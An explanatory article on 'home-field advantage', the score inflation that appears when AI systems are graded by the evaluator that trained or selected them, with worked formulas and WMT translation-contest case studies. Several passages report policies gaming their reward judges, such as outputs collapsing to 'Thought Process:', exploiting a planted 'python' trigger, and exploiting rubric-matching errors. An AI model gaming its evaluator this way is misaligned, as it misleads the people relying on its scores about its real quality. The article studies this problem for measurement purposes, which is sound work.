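# Home-field advantage when AI systems are graded by the evaluator that trained them

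## How an evaluator comes to favour the system it shaped

Home-field advantage is the part of an AI system's measured gain that appears only on the evaluator that helped shape the system. An evaluator is anything that scores outputs, such as a formula, a test suite, a trained model or a group of human raters. Developers use evaluators to grade finished systems and also to build them, by training a model towards higher scores or by discarding outputs that score badly. When the same evaluator is used for both, the final score combines real improvement with improvement that would not show up on any outside evaluator.

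Systems are commonly graded by the evaluator that shaped them in machine translation, document search, chat assistants and mathematics, and lately in research that AI agents carry out themselves. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A team picks the best evaluator it can get, then tunes against it and reports its scores because it is the best. The training evaluator is the one whose scores shaped the system. An independent evaluator had no part in shaping the system and does not share the training evaluator's errors. It is usually easy to find an evaluator that meets the first condition, but much harder to find one that also meets the second.

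### Evaluators and their routes into a system

The oldest automatic evaluators of text are formulas. BLEU, a standard one in translation, measures how much the wording of a translation overlaps with a human reference. An answer checker for mathematics compares the final answer with a key, and a test suite runs a program to check that it behaves correctly. Trained metrics replace the fixed rule with a neural network that predicts human ratings. A judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare outputs, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). A reward model is a network trained to predict preferences, and its score serves as a training signal.

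All of these make mistakes, but of different kinds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites error rates on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Lenient checkers leave more room for a home-field advantage because they accept wrong answers, whereas strict checkers mostly err by rejecting correct ones.

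Researchers have long treated metrics and reward models as separate subjects. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that they are the same kind of object because both score the quality of generated text and both are meant to agree with human raters. They differ in use, and somewhat in breadth, since a metric usually covers one task and a reward model covers many. By 2021, researchers were trying out BLEURT, a translation metric introduced in 2020, as a reward model.

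Researchers who work on evaluation metrics and those who work on reward models seldom cite each other. In Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of citations were between the two groups. One result is duplicated effort. CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but the benchmark's creators had not tested any translation metric. Hidden overlap between training and evaluation matters more for home-field advantage. Developers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models, and Gehrmann finds that they give little thought to which metrics they use. A metric can therefore shape a system indirectly, through the reward model, and later be used to test that system as if it were neutral.

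An evaluator can shape a system in three ways. The most direct is choosing outputs. The system produces several candidates for an input, the evaluator scores them, and only the top one goes to the user. This is called reranking, or best-of-n sampling when there are n candidates, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The second way is through training data. The evaluator selects the examples it scores highly from a large pool, or a judge model writes the examples itself. The third is reinforcement learning, where the evaluator supplies the reward. The model in training, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards producing more like those that scored well. Translation researchers call the whole problem metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) separates its direct form (choosing outputs) from its indirect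 form (changing the weights through data or tuning).

An evaluator can also shape a system through its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which an automatic procedure proposes changes to the standing instructions and keeps the ones that score better. In one production case, such a change raised the share of the system's explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change. Keeping the best-scoring prompt, or the best checkpoint of a training run, is still choosing by score, but the choice is between versions of the system rather than single outputs.

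### Three sources of inflation

The general warning is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

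*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. In the extremal form, optimisation moves into conditions where score and goal no longer go together. In the causal form, someone's intervention changes or breaks the link between them, and in the adversarial form, another agent with different aims does so. When a system is graded by the evaluator that trained it, it helps to sort score inflation by what would expose it. This gives a slightly different list: selection on random error, shared taste, and errors that the system learns to exploit.

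Take random error first. Any score is true quality plus some error, and whoever keeps the top scorer keeps a candidate that was probably good and probably also lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the exact split for the simplest case. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of the score's rise that is real equals

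Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the goal and the error have equal variances, half of any rise in score reflects a rise in expected quality. Under these assumptions harder selection never hurts, because expected quality keeps rising with the score, though more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If extreme errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers.

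When candidates are selected by score, random error inflates the scores of those selected. But a model can learn very little from random error, because it has no pattern to reproduce. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions. It still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, but random error in reinforcement learning usually slows progress. An inflated final score is a sign of error that follows a pattern.

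Shared taste is one such regularity. Evaluators have stable preferences that have little to do with quality, such as for certain phrasings or longer outputs. A system comes to share these preferences because it learned from data the evaluator selected, or because the two models had similar training. In Wahi's example, a system acquired the judge's taste for certain vocabulary through optimisation.

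An evaluator's taste includes its beliefs, so a judge that holds a mistaken belief marks the same mistake as correct in others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies, so choosing a better judge from another company may not make the evaluation independent.

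Optimisation can also find errors in the evaluator that the system learns to exploit. When a bad output earns a high score, training makes it more common. In controlled experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" was enough to earn the reward, the model solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Natural weaknesses have much the same effect once a policy finds them. With one judge that was easily swayed by phrases that open a chain of reasoning, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. A checker that is wrong 30% of the time at random can be safer to train on than one that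 is wrong rarely but predictably.

Less absurd exploits are harder to spot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified about 53,000 cases in which a training judge credited a rubric item that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36.0% the item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6% the judge read something into the answer that was not there. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim. A tired human marker might make any of these mistakes, but a policy trained on the judge's scores learns to exploit them.

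Selection alone can exploit an evaluator's flaws, without any learning. Wahi computes a toy case with five possible outputs, one of which has a probability of 0.005, a low true value (0.10) and a perfect score from the evaluator. Best-of-n selection first raises the expected true value from about 0.31 to 0.68. As the number of candidates grows into the thousands, the flawed output nearly always appears among them and is selected, so the expected true value falls towards 0.10.

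### New test items and new evaluators

The standard protection against inflated results in machine learning is held-out data, meaning test items that played no part in training. It guards against memorised answers. It also deals with random error in one common situation: if a team picked the best of many checkpoints by their scores on one set of items, that checkpoint's luck was partly luck with those items, and a new set brings fresh luck. (Reranking is an exception. The selection happens again on every new input, so the inflation comes back each time.)

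Held-out items don't correct for shared taste or exploited errors when the old judge scores them, because both depend on the relation between system and evaluator, which new items leave unchanged. A policy that has learned to write long answers also writes them for new questions, and the judge that overrated length still overrates it. According to Wahi, new inputs under the same judge can expose memorised cases, while a second evaluator can expose a shortcut that works on the original judge across all inputs.

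Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then scored its answers to 300 held-out prompts in each domain. The model improved sharply according to GPT-4o-mini, but a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 found much less improvement when it applied the same rubrics to the same answers. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the judge's scores stayed close to the panel's, so the gap came from the weaker judge rather than the test prompts.

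The same study also shows how a new evaluator can still lack independence. The panel used the training judge's rubrics, so it shared their omissions. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the model from before training when Mahmoud and colleagues had them compare answers without a rubric. This happened even for a policy trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Changing the judge removes the judge's own errors, but not errors in the rubric, the reference answers or the instructions.

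### Measuring the advantage

A raw difference between two evaluators' scores is no measure of home-field advantage, since one evaluator may simply be more generous than the other. The remedy is a reference system, ideally the same model before the training evaluator shaped it. Write T for the training evaluator's score, I for an independent evaluator's score, A for the shaped system and R for the reference. Then

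home-field advantage = [T(A) − T(R)] − [I(A) − I(R)].

Home-field advantage is the gain on the training evaluator minus the gain on the independent one. General leniency cancels out because it raises an evaluator's scores for A and R alike. Any favouritism that the reference system already received also cancels out, so the measure captures only what the shaping added. A large advantage is compatible with real progress, and reports should include both gains. Wahi, who proposes the same quantity and calls it a change in proxy gap, also makes this point.

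The subtraction makes sense only if both evaluators score on the same scale. If one spreads its scores twice as widely as the other, a true improvement of 4 points appears as 8 on the first and 4 on the second, and the subtraction gives an advantage of 4 where none exists. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting model averaged zero, then rescaled them. It also helps to give both evaluators the same items, rubric and scoring rule, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, though two judges can still differ in how widely they spread their marks.

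*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) provides figures to which the formula can be applied. Liu and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, many times on medical questions, changing only the judge or judges that supplied the reward. GPT-4o-mini then graded every resulting policy on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics. Because GPT-4o-mini had also trained some of the policies, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the same saved answers.

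| Judge that trained the policy | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek together | 34.68 | 32.18 | 2.50 |

When GPT-4o-mini grades, the policy it trained roughly ties with the DeepSeek-trained policy, leading by 0.08 points. When GLM grades, the same policy clearly loses, trailing by 2.35 points, a swing of 2.43. The swing is smaller against other policies, at 1.14 points against the Qwen-trained policy and only 0.59 against the one that Gemini and DeepSeek trained together. The 95% intervals around the GPT-4o-mini scores are about a point either way, so the direction of the swing is more reliable than its size. The policy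 that GPT-4o trained drops the most between GPT-4o-mini's grading and GLM's, which suggests that a policy can also gain an advantage when its grader is a close relative of the evaluator that trained it.

A crossed design gets further when two systems each have their own training evaluator. Suppose evaluator 1 shaped system A and evaluator 2 shaped system B. Take A's lead over B on evaluator 1 and subtract A's lead over B on evaluator 2:

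[E1(A) − E1(B)] − [E2(A) − E2(B)].

If A is better than B, that difference is part of A's lead under both evaluators, so it cancels when one lead is subtracted from the other. If evaluator 1 is more generous than evaluator 2, that cancels too, because each lead compares scores from the same evaluator. What remains is the sum of the two home advantages, less any favour that each evaluator shows to the other's system. Half of this is the average advantage per system. The design does not show which system had the larger advantage, and it still needs a common scale. It also cannot detect a bias that both evaluators share towards both systems. For example, if both evaluators overrate long answers and both systems are long-winded, the bias will not appear in the result.

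*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, extends the idea by having each of eleven models grade the conversations of all eleven, itself included. Judge severity affected the marks far more than favouritism did, with average marks running from 0.404 to 0.720 depending on the judge. The study therefore isolates favouritism by subtracting each model's average mark as a speaker and its average severity as a judge. All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave itself 12.9 points too many, and Ministral-3-8B only 0.5. The study did not tune the models against the judges, so these figures reflect the taste a model shares with itself, as speaker and judge, before any optimisation.

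### A worked example: the best of sixteen

The numbers in this example are invented. A system writes 16 answers to each question. Their true quality is normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The system keeps the answer with the highest score. The reference system writes only one answer to each question, so its quality and score both average zero.

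The score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each have a variance of 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Because quality and error have equal variances, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that true quality rises by 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error. Testing on new questions doesn't change this, because the system again picks the best of 16 and the same evaluator again reports 2.50.

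Suppose a second evaluator's errors are independent of the first one's. It was not used to choose the winners, so its errors on them average zero, and it reports a gain of 1.25. This gives the correct home-field advantage of 2.50 − 1.25 = 1.25.

Suppose instead that the second evaluator's errors correlate 0.5 with the first one's. On the winning answers, the second evaluator then repeats half of the first one's lucky error, about 0.62, and reports a gain of about 1.87. The measured advantage is only about 0.62. The other half of the inflation is counted as quality, and a reader can't detect this from the two scores alone.

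A correlation of 0.5 is on the high side for real judges but within their range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the standard. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs, and the nine together provided about as much information as two independent voters. These were right-or-wrong verdicts, so the figure applies only roughly to scores. With a correlation of 0.39, the second evaluator in the example would give a score of 1.74, and the measured advantage would be 0.76 instead of the true 1.25. Averaging the scores of a panel of such judges would reduce the scatter but still give about 1.74 if each judge repeats 39% of the training evaluator's error on the winning answers.

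## Translation contests: automatic rankings against human rankings

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest for translation systems in which teams translate the same new documents. The organisers add translations from commercial language models and online services. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers ranked the entries with automatic metrics and then had professional annotators score them. Each year one system led the automatic ranking in every language or all but one, but the annotators placed it lower. Its makers had tuned it with metrics related to those used in the automatic ranking.

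### How the contest ranks systems

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe the automatic ranking for 2025, which they call AutoRank. For most languages it combines five evaluators. Two are language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which act as judges under a prompting method called GEMBA. Two are trained metrics, MetricX and XCOMET, which compare a translation with a human reference. The fifth, CometKiwi, sees only the source text and the translation. For each evaluator, the organisers average a system's scores over the test set and rescale the result:

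scaled score = (system − median system) / (best system − system at the 25th percentile).

Leaving the bottom quarter out of the divisor prevents one very bad system from compressing the differences between the others. The organisers then average the five scaled scores and rescale the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. An AutoRank of 4.4 therefore measures a system's distance from the best one and doesn't mean it came fourth.

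AutoRank also determines which systems the annotators see. For each language pair, the organisers take the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems (open weights, at most 20 billion parameters), then add the highest-ranked remaining systems until they have about 18. A system below the cut keeps its automatic rank as its official result, so annotators can't correct the rank if the metrics underrate the system. For English to Ukrainian, 24 systems fell below the cut.

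The annotators mostly use Error Span Annotation (ESA). They mark each error as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. For two of the 16 language pairs, they use an older protocol, MQM, in which they also classify each error. A formula then adds up the penalties, so MQM scores are negative. The organisers sort systems by average score and run a paired significance test. A system whose score does not differ significantly from its neighbours' scores gets a range of ranks, such as 2–4.

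### WMT24: one metric chose the outputs and ranked them

Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs in 2024. In the human ranking, it won in eight pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024).

The organisers attributed the difference to COMET, a trained metric that Tower used in a form of reranking called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates many translations of a text, COMET scores each one using the others as references, and the system outputs the translation with the highest average score. The organisers then used COMET to rank the systems. As with any reranking, using new test documents did not protect against this bias.

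The organisers call this explanation likely but did not test it. The fall was also small, since eight wins were still the most for any team that entered the contest.

### WMT25: Shy-hunyuan-MT

In August 2025, the organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that automatic results might favour systems that rerank their outputs. The organisers had included the GEMBA judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had already used GEMBA as a reward model.

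One of these was the team behind Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Tencent's Hunyuan. According to the organisers, the team trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several translations of a text and rewards those that score above the group's average. The reward came from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. AutoRank instead used a smaller XCOMET and GEMBA with two other judges. It also used CometKiwi, which comes from the same COMET line as XCOMET. MetricX was the only one of AutoRank's five evaluators not obviously related to the reward.

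Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the human evaluation, where annotators placed it in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, excluding human translations. The human ranks below count the human translation as an entrant.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human rank |
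|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.0 | 1–4 | 4.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| English to Russian | 1.0 | 2 | 4.4 | 1 |
| English to Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 4.0 | 6–11 |
| Czech to German | 1.0 | 4–7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| English to Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| English to Estonian | 1.0 | 5–6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 2–4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 5.8 | 4 |
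| English to Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.0 | 1 |

Across the 15 language pairs that Shy-hunyuan-MT won in the automatic ranking, its median place with annotators was fourth among machine systems. Its large automatic lead disappeared in the human ranking. From English to Russian, the runner-up had an AutoRank of 4.2, and the next eight systems were within 1.5 of it. Annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 80.2 points, 3.2 behind Gemini and 2.0 ahead of the next system.

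It was still a good system for its size. It remained the best constrained entrant, winning that category in 10 language pairs.

### Does metric tuning explain the drop?

Measuring Shy-hunyuan-MT's home-field advantage would require human scores for the same model before its reinforcement learning, but the contest didn't include that version. Command A comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers prompted the plain 111-billion-parameter model, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning and MBR decoding. Annotators scored both in seven language pairs that used the full AutoRank, on which lower scores are better.

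| Language pair | AutoRank, plain | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, plain | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
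| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

The tuned version did better automatically in all seven pairs and better with annotators in five, so part of the gain was real. The automatic gain was often out of proportion, though. In Italian, the tuned model overtook Gemini on AutoRank while annotators kept it 3.9 points behind. From Czech to German it improved on AutoRank and became significantly worse for human readers. (Command A was also one of the AutoRank judges. Any favour it showed to its own family would have helped the plain version too.)

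Other systems that reranked with metrics also placed lower in the human rankings than in the automatic ones. In2x, which used MBR decoding, ranked second automatically for English to Japanese but twelfth among machine systems in the human ranking. Laniqo, a 9-billion-parameter system that used both MBR and a reference-free metric, can be compared with TowerPlus-9B, a model of the same size that the organisers ran without reranking. Annotators scored both in seven language pairs. Laniqo led on AutoRank in six and tied in the seventh, but annotators scored TowerPlus-9B higher in six, by as much as 9.8 points for Czech to German. The two models were trained differently, so reranking may not explain the whole reversal.

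If metric tuning inflates AutoRank, systems without such tuning should rise when people do the scoring. Claude 4, which the organisers simply prompted, rose in 13 of the 16 language pairs and kept its place in the other three. In English-to-Chinese translation, it rose from twelfth to third among the machine systems, much further than if only one inflated rival had dropped.

A system that reranks its outputs with metrics can still do better with human annotators than on AutoRank. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter system, also used MBR decoding and a reference-free metric to pick its outputs, yet annotators ranked it higher than AutoRank did in nine of its 12 language pairs. It won English to Chinese outright and rose from seventh to second among machines in Japanese. Kocmi and colleagues report only that some of the systems with shifts like Shy-hunyuan-MT's used metrics in training or reranking.

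Some of the disagreement has other causes. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Metrics easily miss this error because they usually receive no label for the target language. Annotators scored the four systems with the best AutoRank below 4 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, tenth in the automatic ranking, scored 77.0. The metrics would have missed this error in any system, tuned or not. Tuning may still have made it more common, since a metric that ignores dialect doesn't reward a model for keeping it, and the tuned Command A lost 39 points in Egyptian Arabic.

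For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers dropped the trained metrics and judges and used only chrF++, a formula that measures overlap with a human reference. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in Maasai, which a reward from XCOMET and GEMBA does not directly explain. This result is weak evidence, because even the human translation into Maasai scored only 9.6.

The human ranking also has faults. Annotators scored only half of the test set, the passages that systems had translated most differently. The correlation between annotators on shared passages was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. In Serbian, some annotators heavily penalised systems just for writing in the Latin alphabet, and did so inconsistently, with scores from 90 down to 10. A researcher therefore re-annotated 40 Serbian documents. Gemini scored higher than the human translation, which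 scored about the same as Shy-hunyuan-MT and GPT-4.1. This is consistent with Shy-hunyuan-MT's official Serbian rank of 2–4.

The metrics are also poor at ranking good systems against each other, whether or not a system has been tuned to them. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) rescored translations by 37 of the WMT25 systems in seven language pairs and compared the resulting rankings with the annotators'. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for XCOMET. With agreement this low, almost any system that leads an automatic ranking will place lower in the human one. But low agreement alone would not put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of 16 language pairs. That requires an advantage that persists across languages, and the most likely sources are the reward it was trained on and its real quality.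 Unlike a contest, controlled experiments with metrics such as COMET and BLEURT can separate these two causes.

### WMT26: annotators score every system

For 2026 the organisers stopped using metrics to decide which systems people would score. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) promised human evaluation of all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". The WMT (2026) task page allowed an exception for obviously broken systems and ruled out any preliminary automatic ranking. Annotators also switched to a contrastive protocol, in which they rate several translations of a text at once, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes.

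The organisers released the human scores, and Kanojia and colleagues used them to check their own entry. They had set out to build substitute reference translations for languages without human ones. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, and a selector picked the best using metric scores. The first version of the selector, which combined MetricX and CometKiwi, often chose fluent text in the wrong language. Of its 198 choices for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. They trace this to the selection step, where the metrics scored such text slightly above correct translations.

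Kanojia and colleagues chose among different models' translations mainly by MetricX score, with a penalty for output in the wrong language, and entered the result in the contest. Annotators gave the entry an average of 75.8 points, which placed it thirteenth of 44 systems. On passages where the selector had chosen a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry scored within 2.1 points of each of the six strongest systems. On passages where it had chosen a translation by one of the smaller open models, most of which specialize in translation, the entry scored 14.4 to 17.3 points below all six. Gemini's entry averaged 82.8 on the first group of passages and 82.5 on the second, so the two groups were about equally hard.

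MetricX gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, a specialist translation model, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Annotators gave the TranslateGemma translations that the selector kept an average of 54.1 points, compared with 79.0 for GPT-5.5's and 80.9 for Gemini's. Kanojia and colleagues raise the possibility that the makers of some candidate models had tuned them on the same families of metrics later used to choose among them, which would be an indirect home-field advantage. But the gap could also have arisen without any such tuning, because each document in 2026 came with instructions, on formality or glossary terms for example, and failing to follow them counted as an error. TranslateGemma ran under its own fixed template instead of the contest's prompt, and MetricX did not check the instructions when scoring.

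The finished references favored GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of them. When Kanojia and colleagues ranked the contest's systems by overlap with these references, GPT-5.5 came first, although annotators had placed it eighth. The ranking as a whole was still sound. Where human references also existed, the substitutes reproduced the annotators' order about as well as the human references did (a tau of 0.83 against 0.82).

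An automatic evaluator can also misrank an entrant that nobody tuned. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how the automatic evaluator FACET ranked the same contest's systems. Machine translations that people had corrected got the best average rank, 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. In the reanalysis by Kanojia and colleagues, annotators ranked the from-scratch translations first.

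## A controlled translation experiment with related metrics

Pombal and colleagues kept the translation system fixed and varied only the metric that chose its output. They used Tower-v2-7B, a smaller relative of the model that led the 2024 contest's automatic ranking. They ran it on the WMT23 test set in four directions (English to and from German, and English to and from Chinese) and scored every version with nine metrics. All versions share the same weights, so any difference between them comes from how the output was chosen.

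### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model builds a single translation by adding the most probable next token (a word or part of one) at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Tower also used in the 2024 contest, starts instead from a pool of candidates, here 20. The model draws each token at random but skips any with a probability below 2%. A metric M then scores every candidate against every candidate in the pool, and the one with the highest average becomes the output. With n candidates, candidate i gets

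score(i) = (1/n) × [M(i, 1) + M(i, 2) + … + M(i, n)],

where the second entry is the candidate standing in for the reference. Twenty candidates need 400 comparisons.

Nobody has a correct translation at this point, so the pool stands in for the range of plausible ones. A candidate that resembles most of the pool has a low expected loss against that range, and this expected loss is the "risk" in the name. The metric determines what counts as resemblance, so the output reflects what the metric rewards. The selection does not use the human reference from the final scoring, so a higher final score is not guaranteed. When Pombal and colleagues chose English-to-Chinese translations with BLEU, the BLEU score fell from 44.46 to 44.34.

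A metric that only filters the training data affects the output indirectly, and only to the extent that the model has learned to produce translations the metric scores highly. MBR uses the metric directly to choose the translation of each test sentence.

### COMET against BLEURT

COMET and BLEURT are both trained metrics that compare a translation with a reference. For English to Chinese, the crossed results were:

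| How the system chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 1.29 |

Decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, while BLEURT fell slightly and chrF, a formula that measures overlapping letter sequences, fell by 3.48. Decoding with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 1.44 and lowered COMET. A developer who looked at only one of these two metrics, COMET or BLEURT, would pick the version decoded with that metric.

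The difference of differences takes the COMET version's lead on COMET and subtracts its lead on BLEURT:

(88.38 − 87.06) − (72.55 − 74.33) = 1.32 + 1.78 = 3.10.

That is an average advantage of 1.55 points per version, more than the average gain of 1.30 points that the versions made on their own metrics. These two metrics alone therefore show no real improvement. The 1.55 figure is only approximate because the two scales differ in spread, but each metric clearly ranks its own version first.

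The small losses on the opposing metric are less robust. When Pombal and colleagues enlarged the pool to 50 candidates, COMET decoding produced almost the same BLEURT score as greedy decoding, and BLEURT decoding slightly raised the COMET score. The difference of differences still grew, to 3.49, because each metric's score for the translations selected with it rose further. Tower-v2-70B, a model ten times larger, gave a difference of differences of 3.00 with 20 candidates.

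In the other three directions the figure was smaller: 2.41 for English to German, 1.43 for Chinese to English and 1.09 for German to English. In those directions, each metric also scored the other's version higher than greedy decoding. From English to German, COMET decoding raised COMET by 1.31 and BLEURT by 0.99. The crossed design can't show whether those 0.99 points reflect better translation or a bias that the two metrics share.

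### Weaker effects from filtered data

For the filtering experiment, Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small general model, on sets of 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They selected one set each with versions of CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX that need no reference, and a fourth at random. No two of the metric-selected sets shared more than about 3% of their combined examples.

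In English-to-Chinese translation, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on data selected by that metric. All three models still beat the one trained on random data by most metrics. BLEU also rose for all three, whereas it had dropped by more than 4 points under MBR with COMET.

The home preference disappears in the other directions. For English to German, German to English and Chinese to English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection got the best score on all three selecting metrics. For German to English, the model trained on MetricX's selection scored worse on MetricX than the model trained on a random selection (7.34 against 5.94, where lower is better). Differences in the quality of the selected data evidently outweighed any home preference. The comparison with MBR is loose, since the two experiments used different models and mostly different metrics, but it fits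 Pombal and colleagues' expectation that a metric distorts evaluation more when it picks the outputs directly.

Language-model judges behaved like the trained metrics. Prometheus 2, an open judge with 7 billion parameters, scored greedy Chinese-to-English translations at 3.54. When the outputs were selected by MBR with Prometheus, its score rose to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The score from InstructScore, a second model-based evaluator, barely changed (−6.07 to −5.99). Selecting outputs with COMET raised the Prometheus score by only 0.04.

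### What happens to individual translations

An average over a test set does not show whether a metric overrates every translation a little or some of them a lot, so Pombal and colleagues compared individual translations. They started from Tower-v2-7B with greedy decoding, translating English to Chinese, and tested two upgrades. One replaced the model with the 70B version and kept greedy decoding, which uses no metric. The other kept the 7B model and switched to MBR decoding with COMET.

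With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. With COMET decoding, they agreed for about 63%, but for roughly 33% COMET went up while chrF went down. Those translations cause the disagreement in the averages. Where chrF did not change, COMET also rose by almost 2 points on average. Pombal and colleagues cite a conversion from earlier work by which a gain of that size, without interference, would mean that people prefer the new system about 95% of the time. They rightly decline to apply it here.

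They then repeated the comparison using BLEURT to choose the outputs. Although COMET was not used in the selection, its scores were again too high relative to the corresponding chrF scores, but by less than before. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same sentence. Some of that correlation comes from both metrics tracking quality, and some comes from shared errors, as in the earlier best-of-sixteen example.

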